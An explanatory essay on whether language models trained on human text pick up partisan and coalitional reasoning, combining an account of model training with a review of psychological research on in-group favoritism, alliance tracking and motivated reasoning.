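# Will models trained on human text inherit coalitional and partisan reasoning?

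## What is being asked, and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next from the words so far. Companies build chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT on these models, and people use the assistants to summarize news, draft arguments and think through political questions. The models learn to predict from an enormous body of human writing, much of which takes sides. Human political thinking seems to draw on coalitional psychology, which people use to form, track and defend alliances. For example, Pietraszewski (2015), in *Constituents of political cognition*, reported experiments in which party politics engaged the mind's systems for detecting alliances. The question is whether a program that learns from human writing acquires this psychology too, or only parts of it.

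Suppose a staff member accuses a member of the US Congress of sexual harassment. She told a colleague about it the same week, nobody else saw it happen, and the politician denies it. We could write two versions of this case that differ only in whether the accused is a Democrat or a Republican, then give each version to a chat assistant in a separate conversation and ask how credible the allegation is and whether the politician should resign.

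Psychologists have studied much the same question in people. *Partisan Bias in Responses to Sexual Misconduct Allegations Against Male Politicians* describes two studies, the first with 182 Democrats and 159 Republicans, of how legitimate people find a female staffer's allegation when the accused does or does not belong to their own party. In both studies, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to find the allegation legitimate, whichever party the accused belonged to. That is a difference in general skepticism and is not evidence of a double standard, which means judging two relevantly similar cases differently because of whose side each concerns. Finding a double standard requires comparing the same judges' verdicts on Democrats and on Republicans. The first study found no significant difference of that kind. In the second, Republican participants found the allegation more legitimate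 when the accused was a Democrat, and Democratic participants showed no such pattern.

If the assistant goes easier on one of the two politicians, most people would call it biased, but the word doesn't specify what has gone wrong. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025), a post by the company that makes Claude, acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that political scientists avoid the term. In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate and the truth, but in politics it usually means a departure from neutrality, which nobody has defined well enough to measure from. It is better to separate the different things the word can mean.

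### Four things that "bias" runs together

*Partisan lean* is a tendency to give answers closer to one party's typical positions than to the other's. *IssueBench* (2025), a large collection of prompts for testing how models write about political issues, shows that measuring this lean takes two steps. The first is to find out where a model stands on each issue. The second is to get separate information about where the parties or their voters stand, because a position on an issue such as trade doesn't inherently belong to either party. If the parties swapped positions on trade, the same model's measured lean would change.

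A model can lean politically and still treat individuals fairly. An assistant that favors higher taxes and legal abortion whenever someone asks leans left, but it has no double standard if it gives the two accused politicians the same verdict for the same reasons. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a person who hates cats but dislikes all animals equally, and so has no bias against cats in particular. A lean can even affect the misconduct case without producing a double standard, since an assistant whose values make it take harassment very seriously might be harsh on both politicians.

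*In-group favoritism* is treating or describing members of one's own group better than outsiders because of their membership. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested for it by giving models the start of a sentence, such as "We are", and examining how they completed it. A model can show this bias only when it speaks as a member of a group. In the misconduct case, it does so only if someone assigns it a group, for example by telling the assistant to answer as a lifelong Republican. The group need not be political. A model might write warmly about "our" football club and coldly about its rivals without leaning either way on any political issue. Favoritism also need not change how a model judges evidence. A model speaking as a loyal Republican might describe fellow Republicans as decent, hardworking people and still rate the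 allegation against one of them as credible.

*Alliance tracking* means representing which people, groups and positions belong to which side. An encyclopedist can do this without favoring any side, for example by listing which unions back which party and which senators vote together. An assistant needs this ability to summarize an election.

In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model recognized Spanish politicians separately from whether it favored them. They first asked the model 20 times about each of three party leaders, and also about two invented names and an opaque code. The model named the right party for each leader every time and never claimed to recognize the controls, which showed that the leaders' names carried political information. They then tested whether a politician's name changed the model's reaction to a message.

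*Partisan motivated reasoning* is weighing evidence or arguments by whether they help one's side. In the misconduct case, an assistant that reasoned this way would treat the colleague's account as strong corroboration when the accused is a Republican and as hearsay when the accused is a Democrat. Such an assistant might have no lean on taxes or abortion, and it might never say "we" about either party. But it does need alliance tracking, because it can't weigh evidence by which side the evidence helps without some representation of the sides. An assistant could, however, track alliances without taking sides.

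Motivated reasoning is also the hardest of the four to establish, because different verdicts do not prove it. *Reasoning about climate change* explains that people with different prior beliefs can reach different conclusions from the same evidence while all trying to be accurate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an allegation is true after hearing some evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the allegation is true than if it is false. Suppose a judge gives even odds to allegations against one party's politicians and odds of one to two to allegations against the other's. If the colleague's account has a likelihood ratio of two, the judge ends up at 67 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second. The starting odds may be mistaken, or may themselves come from political loyalty, but the judge gave the account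 the same weight in both cases. A judge engaged in motivated reasoning would give the same account a different likelihood ratio depending on the politician's party.

*Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* points out that a person may resist evidence to protect a party or a political value such as equality or authority. In a two-party country, both motives usually lead to the same conclusion, so researchers there have trouble telling them apart. This is easier in countries with several parties, where people with similar values can support different parties.

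Researchers can test the effect of a label by changing it while keeping the evidence the same. Yeste and colleagues took 1,075 posts by the three Spanish leaders, removed identifying names, and showed the model each post under four conditions, once with no author and once attributed to each leader. The effect of a name is the score with the name minus the score without it. Without the anonymous condition, nobody could tell a penalty for one leader from a bonus for another. *Polistemics* (2026), a test of models as sources of election information, instead replaces real party names with labels such as "Party A". If a difference in how a model treats the parties disappears when their names are removed, the names were causing it.

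Swapping names does not work for every post. A post that speaks for the government fits only the prime minister, and a simple keyword rule marked 46 percent of the Spanish posts as implausible under at least one of the three names. Phan and colleagues avoid the problem by pairing different subjects that play similar roles, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and asking a model for the same kind of text about each. This covers far more of politics, but Obama and Reagan differ in much besides their party, so a model might have good reasons to write about them differently. For the narrow question of double standards, an exact swap is better evidence where one is possible.

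### From predicting text to answering questions

Where in a model's training could any of these four things come from? Training has two main phases. In the first, called pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a document and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next token more probable. This happens trillions of times. As Savcisens (2025) observes in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, the objective rewards likely text whether or not it is true. A campaign speech and a careful correction of that speech are equally good training material.

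The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text and is not yet an assistant. Predicting text well can require a model to represent what each person in it believes and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of continuing a story in which Linda asks David, a former coworker, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. Similarly, to predict both sides of a web forum thread in which two partisans argue over a harassment allegation, a model must capture how each of them would handle the colleague's account. The paper uses the word persona for a character that a model can simulate in this way. The term also covers any identity that a user or developer tells a model to speak as.

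The second phase, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and intermediate versions for every stage of one family of models. Pretraining ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, all the training that produced the base model took about 47 days on a large computing cluster, and post-training took about nine. Late in the first phase, during a 100-billion-token stage called midtraining, the developers deliberately added examples of instructions and step-by-step reasoning. The Olmo 3 base model had therefore already seen some of the material that makes an assistant, which matters to anyone who wants to use base models as a record of what human text alone teaches.

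Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but now on prompts paired with good responses, so that it learns to follow instructions and answer in a suitable form.

The next stage, preference training, uses comparisons between answers. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgments of which answer is better. The reward model scores answers to prompts, and training adjusts the language model to maximize the average score of its own answers (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, 2025). A newer technique, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and fine-tunes the language model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026).

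The preferences don't have to come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the Olmo 3 developers made their preference data. For 125,000 of the pairs, a fairly large model wrote the chosen answer and a much smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one. For another portion, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected answers from those written by a pool of 23 open models. So a political habit that a model acquires at this stage may come from human raters, another model, or whatever distinguishes large models' answers from small ones'.

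Many developers add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned score with an automatic check. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the known correct one and 0 otherwise, which suits mathematics and programming. A question such as whether a politician should resign has no known correct answer to check against, so the model's response has to be judged some other way.

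Developers sometimes specify explicitly how a model should handle politics. Anthropic, for example, rewards Claude for responses that fit a written list of character traits, one of which is to try to answer so that nobody could identify the model as either conservative or liberal.

Marks and colleagues propose that a base model can simulate a huge number of characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the product behaves. The partisans on the web forum remain among the characters the model can play after post-training. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this account may be incomplete. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter companion piece, leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals of their own, beyond producing plausible text, and whether longer post-training will make future models less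 like personas.

### Three meanings of "inherit"

The word "inherit" is as ambiguous as "bias". Saying that a model inherits partisan reasoning from human text could mean any of three things.

Inheritance could mean that a model copies positions from its training data. If most of the writing on harassment in that data favors stricter rules, the model may favor them too when someone asks. This inheritance of content gives the model a lean, but we can't infer from that lean how the model would treat two accused politicians.

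Inheriting partisan reasoning could mean that the model is able to imitate partisans. When asked to write as a Republican strategist, such a model finds holes in an allegation against a Republican, and it finds the same holes when asked to defend a Democrat as a Democratic strategist. Predicting human text well more or less requires this ability, and developers want models to have it. Anthropic, for example, says it wants Claude to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognize. The ability doesn't show that the model is itself partisan, just as playing a bigot convincingly shows an actor's skill and understanding but doesn't show that the actor is a bigot.

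Or it could mean that the model reasons as a partisan by default. Even when nobody assigns it a role or hints at the answer they would like, the assistant discounts the colleague's account when it hurts one party and accepts it when it hurts the other. This is the strongest of the three claims, and a model's ability to imitate a partisan on request is not evidence for it.

Even the phrase "by default" needs care. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a model has a family of response patterns, which vary with the role, the instructions and the wording of the prompt, rather than a single underlying ideology. They therefore repeated their measurements of models' political positions without the role instructions. If Marks and colleagues are right, though, a character still answers when the prompt assigns no role, and that character is the Assistant. The question about defaults is then whether the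 Assistant itself has the partisan's habits or merely shares a model with characters who do.

Reasoning "as a partisan" must also refer to a pattern in what the model writes. Aldahoul and colleagues list forces that keep a person's political views consistent, including social identity and the damage inconsistency does to their reputation, and note that none of these forces act on language models. A model could reproduce the double standard exactly without having anything like a partisan's reasons for it.

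Finally, whether a model inherited a double standard depends on where the double standard came from. If it appears only after preference training, it did not come directly from the pretraining text, even if it looks human. The natural test is to compare a base model with the assistant built from it, but this test is imperfect because some base models were already trained on assistant-style data. A human habit that first appears in post-training can also still come from human text indirectly, if other models trained on human text wrote the answers used in post-training.

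## What coalitional psychology says about people

To recognize partisan habits in a language model, we need to know what they look like in people and how strong the evidence for them is. The hypothesis of coalitional psychology is that these habits come from mental mechanisms that evolved for life in coalitions. A coalition is a set of individuals who are seen, by themselves or by others, as likely to act together and support one another against rivals. Careful experiments support some parts of the hypothesis, while other parts rest mostly on evolutionary reasoning.

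### Why belonging comes before policy

John Tooby, one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, laid out that reasoning in *Coalitional Instincts*, a short essay for the website Edge. He begins with fights between animals. A dominant male elephant seal can keep every other male from mating, even though the second- and third-ranked males could beat him together. They never do, because they can't coordinate. Animals that could coordinate would gain enormously, since two can beat one, three can beat two, and so on. Once some individuals fight in teams, everyone else needs a team too.

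Living among teams also takes new mental skills. If Zoe harms Ann, then Ann's ally Ben is likely to turn against Zoe, even though Zoe has done nothing to him. Pietraszewski calls this a kind of action at a distance. To anticipate it, an onlooker has to know who is allied with whom, preferably before a conflict starts.

Tooby infers that the urge to belong to a coalition is older than any policy and doesn't depend on one. Without a coalition, our ancestors would have been at the mercy of everyone around them, whatever they thought about how to divide meat. On this view, people usually join a side because they need one and then adopt its beliefs, rather than forming opinions first and looking for others who share them. Those beliefs can be strange because their function is to hold the group together.

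The same reasoning suggests why partisans exaggerate. To be accepted, members must show that they support their own group more than its rivals, and a plain truth doesn't show this because any honest person might say it. Suppose 60 percent of a party's loyal supporters would remark that prices rose last year, and so would 60 percent of everyone else. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then one, so a listener learns nothing about the speaker's loyalties from the remark. Now suppose 20 percent of the loyalists would say that the other party raised prices on purpose to ruin the country, but only 1 percent of everyone else would. The ratio is then 20, and a listener who started with even odds that the speaker was a loyalist should now be about 95 percent sure. The accusation is much better evidence of loyalty because it is so hard to explain as an honest report.

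Tooby also concludes that groups lose interest in a moral cause once everybody agrees on it, because the cause no longer embarrasses a rival. His example is slavery, which still exists but attracts few active abolitionists. He further concludes that groups badly damage themselves by uniting around factual claims. Members of a party united by supernatural beliefs can change their minds about economics without seeming disloyal, but when a scientific claim unites a group, a member who questions it for good reasons looks like a traitor.

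The essay reports no experiments, and some of the behavior it describes has other explanations. People also exaggerate to get attention, or because they are angry and believe what they are saying. Researchers can't observe the ancestral conflicts, but they can check whether people today have the habits those conflicts would have produced.

### Favoring a group and keeping track of sides

Around 1970, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues in Bristol tested how little it takes for people to favor their own group. They asked schoolboys to estimate the number of dots on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then told each boy privately which group he belonged to, such as the boys who preferred Klee, but they had actually assigned the groups at random. The groups had no shared history or quarrel and never met, and no boy knew who else was in his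 group.

Each boy then divided small sums of money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and a group. He could never give anything to himself. Most boys gave more to members of their own group. Some choices also tested whether the boys wanted their group to earn as much as possible or to earn more than the other group. In one, the options ranged from 7 points for the boy in one's own group and 1 for the boy in the other group, through 13 for each, to 19 for the boy in one's own group and 25 for the other. A boy who cared only about his own group's earnings would pick the last option. The boys leaned toward options that gave their group less than it could have had but more than the other group.

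This became known as the minimal-group experiment, and it is the standard demonstration of in-group favoritism. It fits Tooby's claim that people can take a side before there is anything to disagree about. It doesn't show why the boys favored their own group. They may have felt some attachment to it, or they may have expected its other members to favor them in return.

Favoring a group requires knowing who is in it. People may sort others by alliance without noticing, so instead of just asking them, psychologists use the "Who said what?" test to look for the sorting in memory mistakes. Participants see a series of photographs, each paired with a statement, and then spend a minute on an unrelated task. In a surprise test, they then see all the photographs at once and have to say who made each statement. Nearly everyone gets many wrong, and participants who have mentally sorted the speakers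 by team tend to confuse teammates with each other.

Robert Kurzban, Tooby and Leda Cosmides used this test in 2001 to study race. For decades, psychologists had tried and failed to reduce how strongly people sort others by race. Kurzban and his colleagues thought the mind was unlikely to have evolved special machinery for race, because race was not a feature of ancestral social life. They suggested that people might use race as a clue to who is allied with whom, and stop using it when it no longer predicts alliances. As Pietraszewski recounts, the researchers showed participants two basketball teams, each half Black and half white, taunting each other. When all the players wore gray, participants sorted them by both team and race. When the teams wore different colors, participants sorted more by team and less by race.

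Sex and age differ from race because they mattered throughout human evolution for reasons other than alliances, such as choosing a mate or judging what someone can do. If the theory is right, people should keep sorting others by sex and age even when neither predicts who is on whose side. The 2001 evidence was mixed, because sorting by sex also fell somewhat, though less than sorting by race.

Pietraszewski and four coauthors, including Tooby and Cosmides, ran a stricter test with political parties in place of teams. They showed 491 undergraduates eight people in gray T-shirts, who each made three political statements. Four wore a Democratic donkey button and four wore a Republican elephant button. Each statement had a neutral part, such as a worry about the cost of healthcare, and a partisan part, such as a call to get government out of it. The speakers never argued or cooperated. In the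 version about race, each party had two Black and two white supporters, so race revealed nothing about party. A comparison group saw the same faces with meaningless buttons and heard only the neutral parts.

The researchers also had to stop participants from matching Republican statements to elephant buttons in the memory test. One group therefore saw the buttons again with only the neutral parts of the statements, while another saw the partisan parts without the buttons. Either way, participants could systematically confuse members of the same party only if they had already connected speaker, statement and party in memory.

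The researchers correct the counts of mistakes for chance. Suppose a Black Democrat made a statement. Of the seven wrong answers, one is the other Black Democrat, two are Black Republicans, two are white Democrats and two are white Republicans, so someone guessing at random would pick the same-race, same-party person half as often as each of the other kinds. The researchers therefore divide the counts for the other three kinds by two.

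Imagine a participant who gets 8 of the 24 statements right and 16 wrong:

| Person wrongly chosen | Mistakes | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Same race, same party | 4 | 4 |
| Same race, different party | 4 | 2 |
| Different race, same party | 6 | 3 |
| Different race, different party | 2 | 1 |

This participant made 7 same-party mistakes (4 + 3) and 3 different-party mistakes (2 + 1), a difference of 4. By race, the 10 mistakes split into 6 same-race (4 + 2) and 4 different-race (3 + 1), a difference of 2. The participant has sorted the speakers by both party and race, but more by party. The numbers are invented, but they are close to the real averages in the group that saw partisan statements at the memory test, which were 7.02 same-party and 3.29 different-party mistakes, and 6.08 same-race and 4.24 different-race mistakes. Without any party information, the averages for race were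 6.01 and 2.76, a much wider gap.

The next table gives the strength of sorting by race, sex and age as an effect size, r, where zero means no sorting.

| Sorting by | No party information | Party buttons at the memory test | Partisan statements at the memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | .78 | .44 | .56 |
| Sex | .86 | .80 | .86 |
| Age | .88 | .81 | .82 |

Only the declines in sorting by race were statistically significant. Sorting by sex and age should have fallen too if party had merely distracted people from everything else. Participants sorted by party in every version that included it and ignored the meaningless buttons. The results fit the idea that people treat both race and party as information about alliances, and let the more useful one displace the other.

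The speakers' opinions, buttons and party labels appeared together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the effect. It is also evidence only of alliance tracking, not of favoritism.

### Judging evidence by its side

To test whether people judge information by the side it helps, psychologists vary its political implications and keep the rest identical. In 1979, Charles Lord and colleagues asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to rate the methods of invented studies on whether it deters murder. Both groups rated the same methods higher when the results supported their own view. In 2003, Geoffrey Cohen showed Democrats and Republicans a welfare policy and told them that most members of Congress from one party or the other strongly supported it. Both groups liked the policy more when their own party supported it.

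Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined 51 experiments of this kind, with 18,815 American participants. They expressed the bias as a correlation, which would be zero if people judged friendly and unfriendly information alike. The average was .245, which is modest but clearly not zero. It was .235 for liberals (95 percent confidence interval .192 to .276) and .255 for conservatives (.205 to .304). The average difference between the two groups, measured within each study, was .009, which they could not distinguish from zero.

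The bias varied widely around these averages, from nearly absent in some studies to .696 in Cohen's. Ditto and colleagues estimated that in a new study the true difference between liberals and conservatives could plausibly be about .175 in either direction. The average bias was .139 in the nine unpublished studies and .266 in the published ones, so the overall figure may be somewhat too high.

In 27 of the experiments, the researchers changed only the source of the information, such as which party backed a policy. In the other 24, they changed its content, such as what a study found. The average bias was almost the same, at .251 and .236. The experiments that changed only the source are better evidence for coalitional psychology, because a welfare policy involves the same values whichever party backs it.

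*Tribalism is Human Nature* (Clark, Liu and colleagues, 2019) argues that we should start by assuming liberals and conservatives are equally biased, which it calls the "evolutionarily plausible null hypothesis". The argument is that loyal groups outcompeted disloyal ones for thousands of years, and groups rewarded loyal members with status and resources. Liberals and conservatives both descend from the people who did well under those conditions, so it would be odd if only one of them had inherited the resulting biases.

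They give two reasons why loyalty would distort belief in particular. First, people show others what they are prepared to do when they state a belief. Someone who calls abortion immoral, for example, is in effect offering to help restrict it. Second, people argue better for what they sincerely believe, so sincerely holding a convenient belief helps the whole group. Bias should therefore be greatest on questions that matter morally to the group and have no obvious answer.

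Liberals and conservatives can be equally biased overall and still differ greatly on particular topics. Clark and colleagues think conservatives are more biased about human-caused climate change, which threatens an industry important to the Republican coalition. They think liberals are more biased about disadvantaged groups. In one experiment they cite, liberals were more willing to sacrifice a white man than a Black man to save others, while the man's race made no difference to conservatives.

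Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, reject the conclusion that the two sides are equally biased. They object, among other things, that the original researchers chose topics and methods for other purposes, and that these choices tended to hide differences between left and right. Ditto et al. (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, reply that the studies covered many of the main disputes in American politics, including abortion, guns, immigration and taxes. They also see it as an advantage that few of the researchers had a stake in which side would look worse. But they concede that they can't show the topics are representative, and it is hard to see how anyone could define the full set of political topics to sample from. The safest reading is that the two sides were about equally biased on the questions researchers happened to ask.

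Baron and Jost also object that the experiments may not show bias, since it is rational to judge new information in light of what one already believes. Ditto et al. answer that prior beliefs can properly influence what people conclude, but not how much weight they give the evidence. Someone who judged evidence only by whether it fit their existing beliefs could never discover that those beliefs were wrong. Ditto et al. therefore excluded studies that measured only people's final opinions and kept those that asked people to judge the information itself, such as the quality of a study's methods.

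This is a good answer to the extreme case, but it doesn't settle milder ones. A physicist who reads a report of a perpetual-motion machine is right to suspect the methods before finding the flaw. Someone with strong independent reasons to think the death penalty deters murder might likewise be right to suspect a study that found the reverse. So the experiments show that partisans judge the same information differently, but not how much of the difference is irrational.

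John Jost returned to the dispute in *Moral Realism and the Search for Ideological Truth* (Jost and Jost, 2023), written with the philosopher Lawrence Jost. They object that the meta-analysis never tested whether the two sides' existing beliefs were equally accurate. They are right that it didn't, so it can't show which side is right more often, because two people can be equally biased even when one of them happens to be biased toward the truth.

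### Alliance theory

The experiments so far take a person's side as given. They don't explain why the sides believe what they do, or why views on gun control should go together with views on abortion. In *Strange Bedfellows* (2023), Pinsof, Sears and Haselton propose alliance theory, the idea that the contents of political belief systems come from whom people are allied with and change as alliances change. The usual explanation is that each side has its own abstract values, such as equality or respect for authority. Pinsof's doctoral dissertation, *Evolutionary Origins of Political Ideology* (2018), sets out an earlier version of alliance theory in detail.

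The dissertation names three cues that people use to choose allies. The first is similarity, because people who share beliefs and habits find it easier to work together. The second is transitivity, which means sharing friends and enemies. Allies who are friendly with each other are less likely to drag a person into a quarrel between them, and allies who share that person's enemies are less likely to defect to them. The third is instrumentality, or usefulness for one's goals. A shared enemy can outweigh a lack of similarity, so groups with little in common end up in the same party.

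Once people have allies, they argue for them. Human conflicts often turn on persuading bystanders, so it pays to tell the story in a way that favors one's own side. Alliance theory calls the resulting habits propagandistic biases, and there are three kinds:

- Perpetrator biases excuse the wrongs that allies commit. In experiments that Pinsof reviews, people judged a stranger's unethical behavior less harshly if they had learned that the stranger shared their birthday, or if the experimenter had put the two of them in the same arbitrary group.
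- Victim biases magnify the wrongs that allies suffer. When the victim of an imaginary crime was a relative or classmate and not a foreigner, people thought the crime more serious, and the criminal more selfish and more likely to offend again.
- Attributional biases explain success and failure in an ally's favor. Told that someone had done well on a quiz, people tended to credit intelligence if that person was going to be their partner in a trivia game, and an easy quiz if the person was going to be their opponent.

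These biases can be subtle in language. People tend to describe an ally's bad behavior as a single event ("Bob made a rude comment") and a rival's as a trait ("Bob is rude"). Such habits leave traces in writing, but that doesn't establish whether a language model can learn the habits from those traces.

Finally, partisans apply the biases to all the groups on their side at once. Each group has its own conflicts, and a position that helps in one may contradict a position that helps in another. As a result, no single principle explains all the positions partisans take.

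In polls that Pinsof cites, conservatives are more likely than liberals to attribute poverty to a lack of effort and wealth to hard work. Republicans are also more likely to say that immigrants take jobs from Americans and that white people suffer from reverse discrimination. If people are generally responsible for their own hardship, it is unclear why a laid-off factory worker should blame immigration.

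Business owners and working-class white voters have very different incomes, but both help Republicans win elections, and both have rivals among the groups allied with Democrats. According to alliance theory, this gives Republican supporters reason to side with both groups.

Business owners are in conflict with people who want to tax them to pay for welfare, so their allies say that the rich earned their money and that the poor could do the same. Working-class white people compete with immigrants and foreign workers, so their allies say that other people caused their troubles. The attributional bias thus leads them to blame the poor for their own misfortune but to blame others for the misfortune of white workers, and the victim bias leads them to add that white workers face discrimination. A Republican who accepts both stories will defend both allies by opposing handouts in general while still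 wanting the government to rescue struggling factory towns, even though the two positions look philosophically inconsistent.

The theory explains liberals' views in the same way. Liberals are more likely than conservatives to blame poverty on circumstances, but when American marines under attack accidentally killed Iraqi civilians, liberals were more likely to blame the marines' character. The blog post *Are political beliefs the accidental byproduct of political alliances* reproduces a list of such pairs from the 2023 article, including the views that it's unfair for chief executives to earn millions but fair for film stars, and that we should support labor unions but not police unions.

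Pinsof has evidence against the idea that conservatives blame individuals and liberals blame circumstances no matter who is involved. The study that found a partisan difference over the marines found none when people explained why a doctor had tripped. Similarly, Republicans are much less likely than Democrats to support reparations for slavery, but in the same poll both parties supported Germany's reparations to Holocaust survivors. A general tolerance of oppression would not explain that result, but a reluctance to condemn one's own allies might.

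But the theory is easy to overapply. If we infer people's allies from their opinions, any opinion will turn out to favor an ally, so we have to identify allies separately. Pinsof does this by surveying how warmly people feel toward various groups, while admitting that warmth is an imperfect measure of allegiance. Liberals and conservatives do largely agree about which side groups belong to. When they rate how liberal or conservative different groups are, their ratings correlate at .97.

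Words like "excuse" and "magnify" also imply a departure from the truth. A poll in which Democrats see more discrimination against Black Americans than Republicans do shows that the parties disagree, but not whether Democrats are exaggerating it or Republicans are minimizing it. Mismatched judgments are a double standard only if the cases are relevantly similar. A person might support most unions but oppose police unions because police officers carry guns and can arrest people. The birthday experiments avoid this problem because nobody thinks that sharing a birthday makes a misdeed less serious.

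### Alliances or values

The main rival to alliance theory is the worldview conflict hypothesis, which gives values a larger role. On this view, people dislike groups that they think hold opposing attitudes and values. The two theories explain many of the same facts. For example, liberals may be cool toward Christian fundamentalists because fundamentalists side with Republicans, or because the two groups disagree about sex and religion.

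Brandt and Cassario, in *Distinguishing between Worldview Conflict and Shared Alliances*, compared the two explanations using a nationally representative American survey from 2016. Respondents rated their feelings toward 16 groups, including police, feminists, Muslims and rich people, from 0 to 100. For each group, Brandt and Cassario calculated how much the ratings fell with each step along a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. A positive result meant that Republicans liked the group less than Democrats did, and a negative result meant the reverse.

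They then tried to predict these 16 numbers from two measures. The first was how conservative people thought each group was, which they used as a rough measure of the group's values. The second was Donald Trump's share of the group's two-party vote, which they used as a measure of alliance. Partisan animosity correlated at -.84 with perceived ideology and at -.81 with vote share. The correlations are negative because the more conservative people thought a group was, or the more it voted for Trump, the less Republicans disliked it relative to how much Democrats did.

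Overall, neither perceived ideology nor vote choice did noticeably better at predicting how partisans feel about groups, but they failed on different groups. Republicans felt much colder toward Muslims than Democrats did. A theory about values doesn't predict this, because people see Muslims as fairly conservative, which implies that Republicans should like them at least as much as Democrats do. Alliance theory can explain it because American Muslims mostly vote for Democrats. But vote choice made poor predictions for feminists, labor unions, rich people and several other groups. Vote choice came closer for nine groups and perceived ideology for five.

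When Brandt and Cassario put groups' votes and perceived ideology into one model, each improved on predictions from the other alone. If two groups voted identically but people saw one as completely liberal and the other as completely conservative, the model predicts that each step toward the Republican end of the scale would make feelings toward the conservative group about 7 degrees warmer, relative to the liberal one. For two groups with the same perceived ideology but opposite votes, the figure was a little under 5 degrees. Both estimates are rough because the data covered only 16 groups, but the result counts against any version of alliance theory in which values add nothing.

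That depends on what perceived ideology measures. When people call a group "conservative", they may be describing its beliefs or just saying whose side it is on. Alliance theorists use these ratings to identify which groups are allied. If they are right to do so, Brandt and Cassario compared two measures of the same thing. If the ratings do capture values, we still don't know what causes what. People might choose allies who share their values and then dislike their allies' enemies. They might choose allies first and adopt values afterward to justify the choice. Or a clash of values might produce both the rivalry and the dislike. Brandt and Cassario point out that they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. An experiment that gave people new allies and then tracked their values would be more informative than another survey.

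Jost and Jost object instead to theories that reduce ideology to strategy and self-interest. They include the work of Clark and colleagues and an earlier paper by Pinsof and Haselton in this group. They point out that people often support arrangements that work against them. Millions who owned no slaves thought slavery was legitimate, some women endorse sexist beliefs, and some gay people think badly of homosexuality. They explain this with system justification, a motive to see the existing order as fair even when doing so is against one's own interests.

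Alliance theory can explain some of these cases, because allies need not be equals. Pinsof describes alliances in which lower-ranking animals defend higher-ranking ones and both benefit, and a poor voter who defends the rich might be doing something similar. A gay man who despises himself is much harder to explain this way, because it is unclear which ally he helps. If such attitudes are common, loyalty to allies is only one of the motives that shape political belief.

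In *The Full Equation*, Pliskin (2023) accepts that alliances matter but argues that people can be inconsistent and still have values. People often break their own moral rules, and psychologists don't conclude that they have none. Apparent inconsistency may also be a principle with exceptions. In one American survey, 32 percent of Republicans thought a woman should generally be allowed an abortion in the first three months of pregnancy, but 76 percent would allow it after a rape.

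Pliskin also objects that the evidence for alliance theory comes entirely from the United States. With only two parties that can realistically win, Americans have to share a side with people who want very different things, and this should make alliances look more important than they are elsewhere. Where small parties can win seats, voters and politicians need to compromise less, so Pliskin expects their positions to follow their principles more closely. Pliskin suggests having people play economic games of cooperation and conflict, first without political content and then with it, to see how much the political content changes their behavior.

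## The argument for inheritance, its objections and its predictions

Nobody designed language models to have allies. Anyone who expects partisan reasoning from them therefore has to explain how it could pass from people into a computer program. The best explanation goes through the text that people write, and it has four premises:

1. Human text carries traces of coalitional reasoning.
2. Predicting that text well requires modeling the reasoning.
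3. What a model learns about this reasoning becomes available to the assistant that developers build from it.
4. Some of it shows in the assistant's default behavior, when nobody has given it a role or hinted at the answer they want.

The argument could fail at any of these points, with different results. A model might learn partisans' phrases without the habits that produce them. Or it might learn the habits too, but use them only when someone asks it to play a partisan.

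### What partisans put in writing

Human text contains the products of coalitional reasoning. Speeches, editorials and forum arguments are full of the propagandistic biases that alliance theory describes, such as excusing allies' wrongs.

But people mostly write to justify their side, and they say much less about how they chose it. A senator who switches parties because she expects to lose her old party's primary will probably write in her memoir that she switched on principle. If beliefs follow alliances, as Pinsof and colleagues propose, then training on memoirs gives a model the justifications people offer after choosing a side, but very little information about how they chose it.

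Memoirs aren't the only source, because reporters and the senator's rivals will also write about the primary. A model can learn from their accounts that politicians switch sides to save their careers, but knowing how other people choose allies is different from tending to choose allies itself. So the objection narrows the premise but doesn't refute it. Models should pick up partisans' arguments more easily than whatever draws people to a side in the first place.

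The psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives another reason to expect this. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, she argues that culture builds many of the mental mechanisms that process beliefs and behavior, and she calls these mechanisms "cognitive gadgets". Evolutionary psychologists usually assume that people inherit such mechanisms genetically. In her clearest example, literate people have specialized mechanisms for reading, which they acquired because other people taught them. Writing is only five or six thousand years old, too recent for genes to have evolved for it. She thinks culture also builds the mechanisms for language, imitation and working out what others are thinking.

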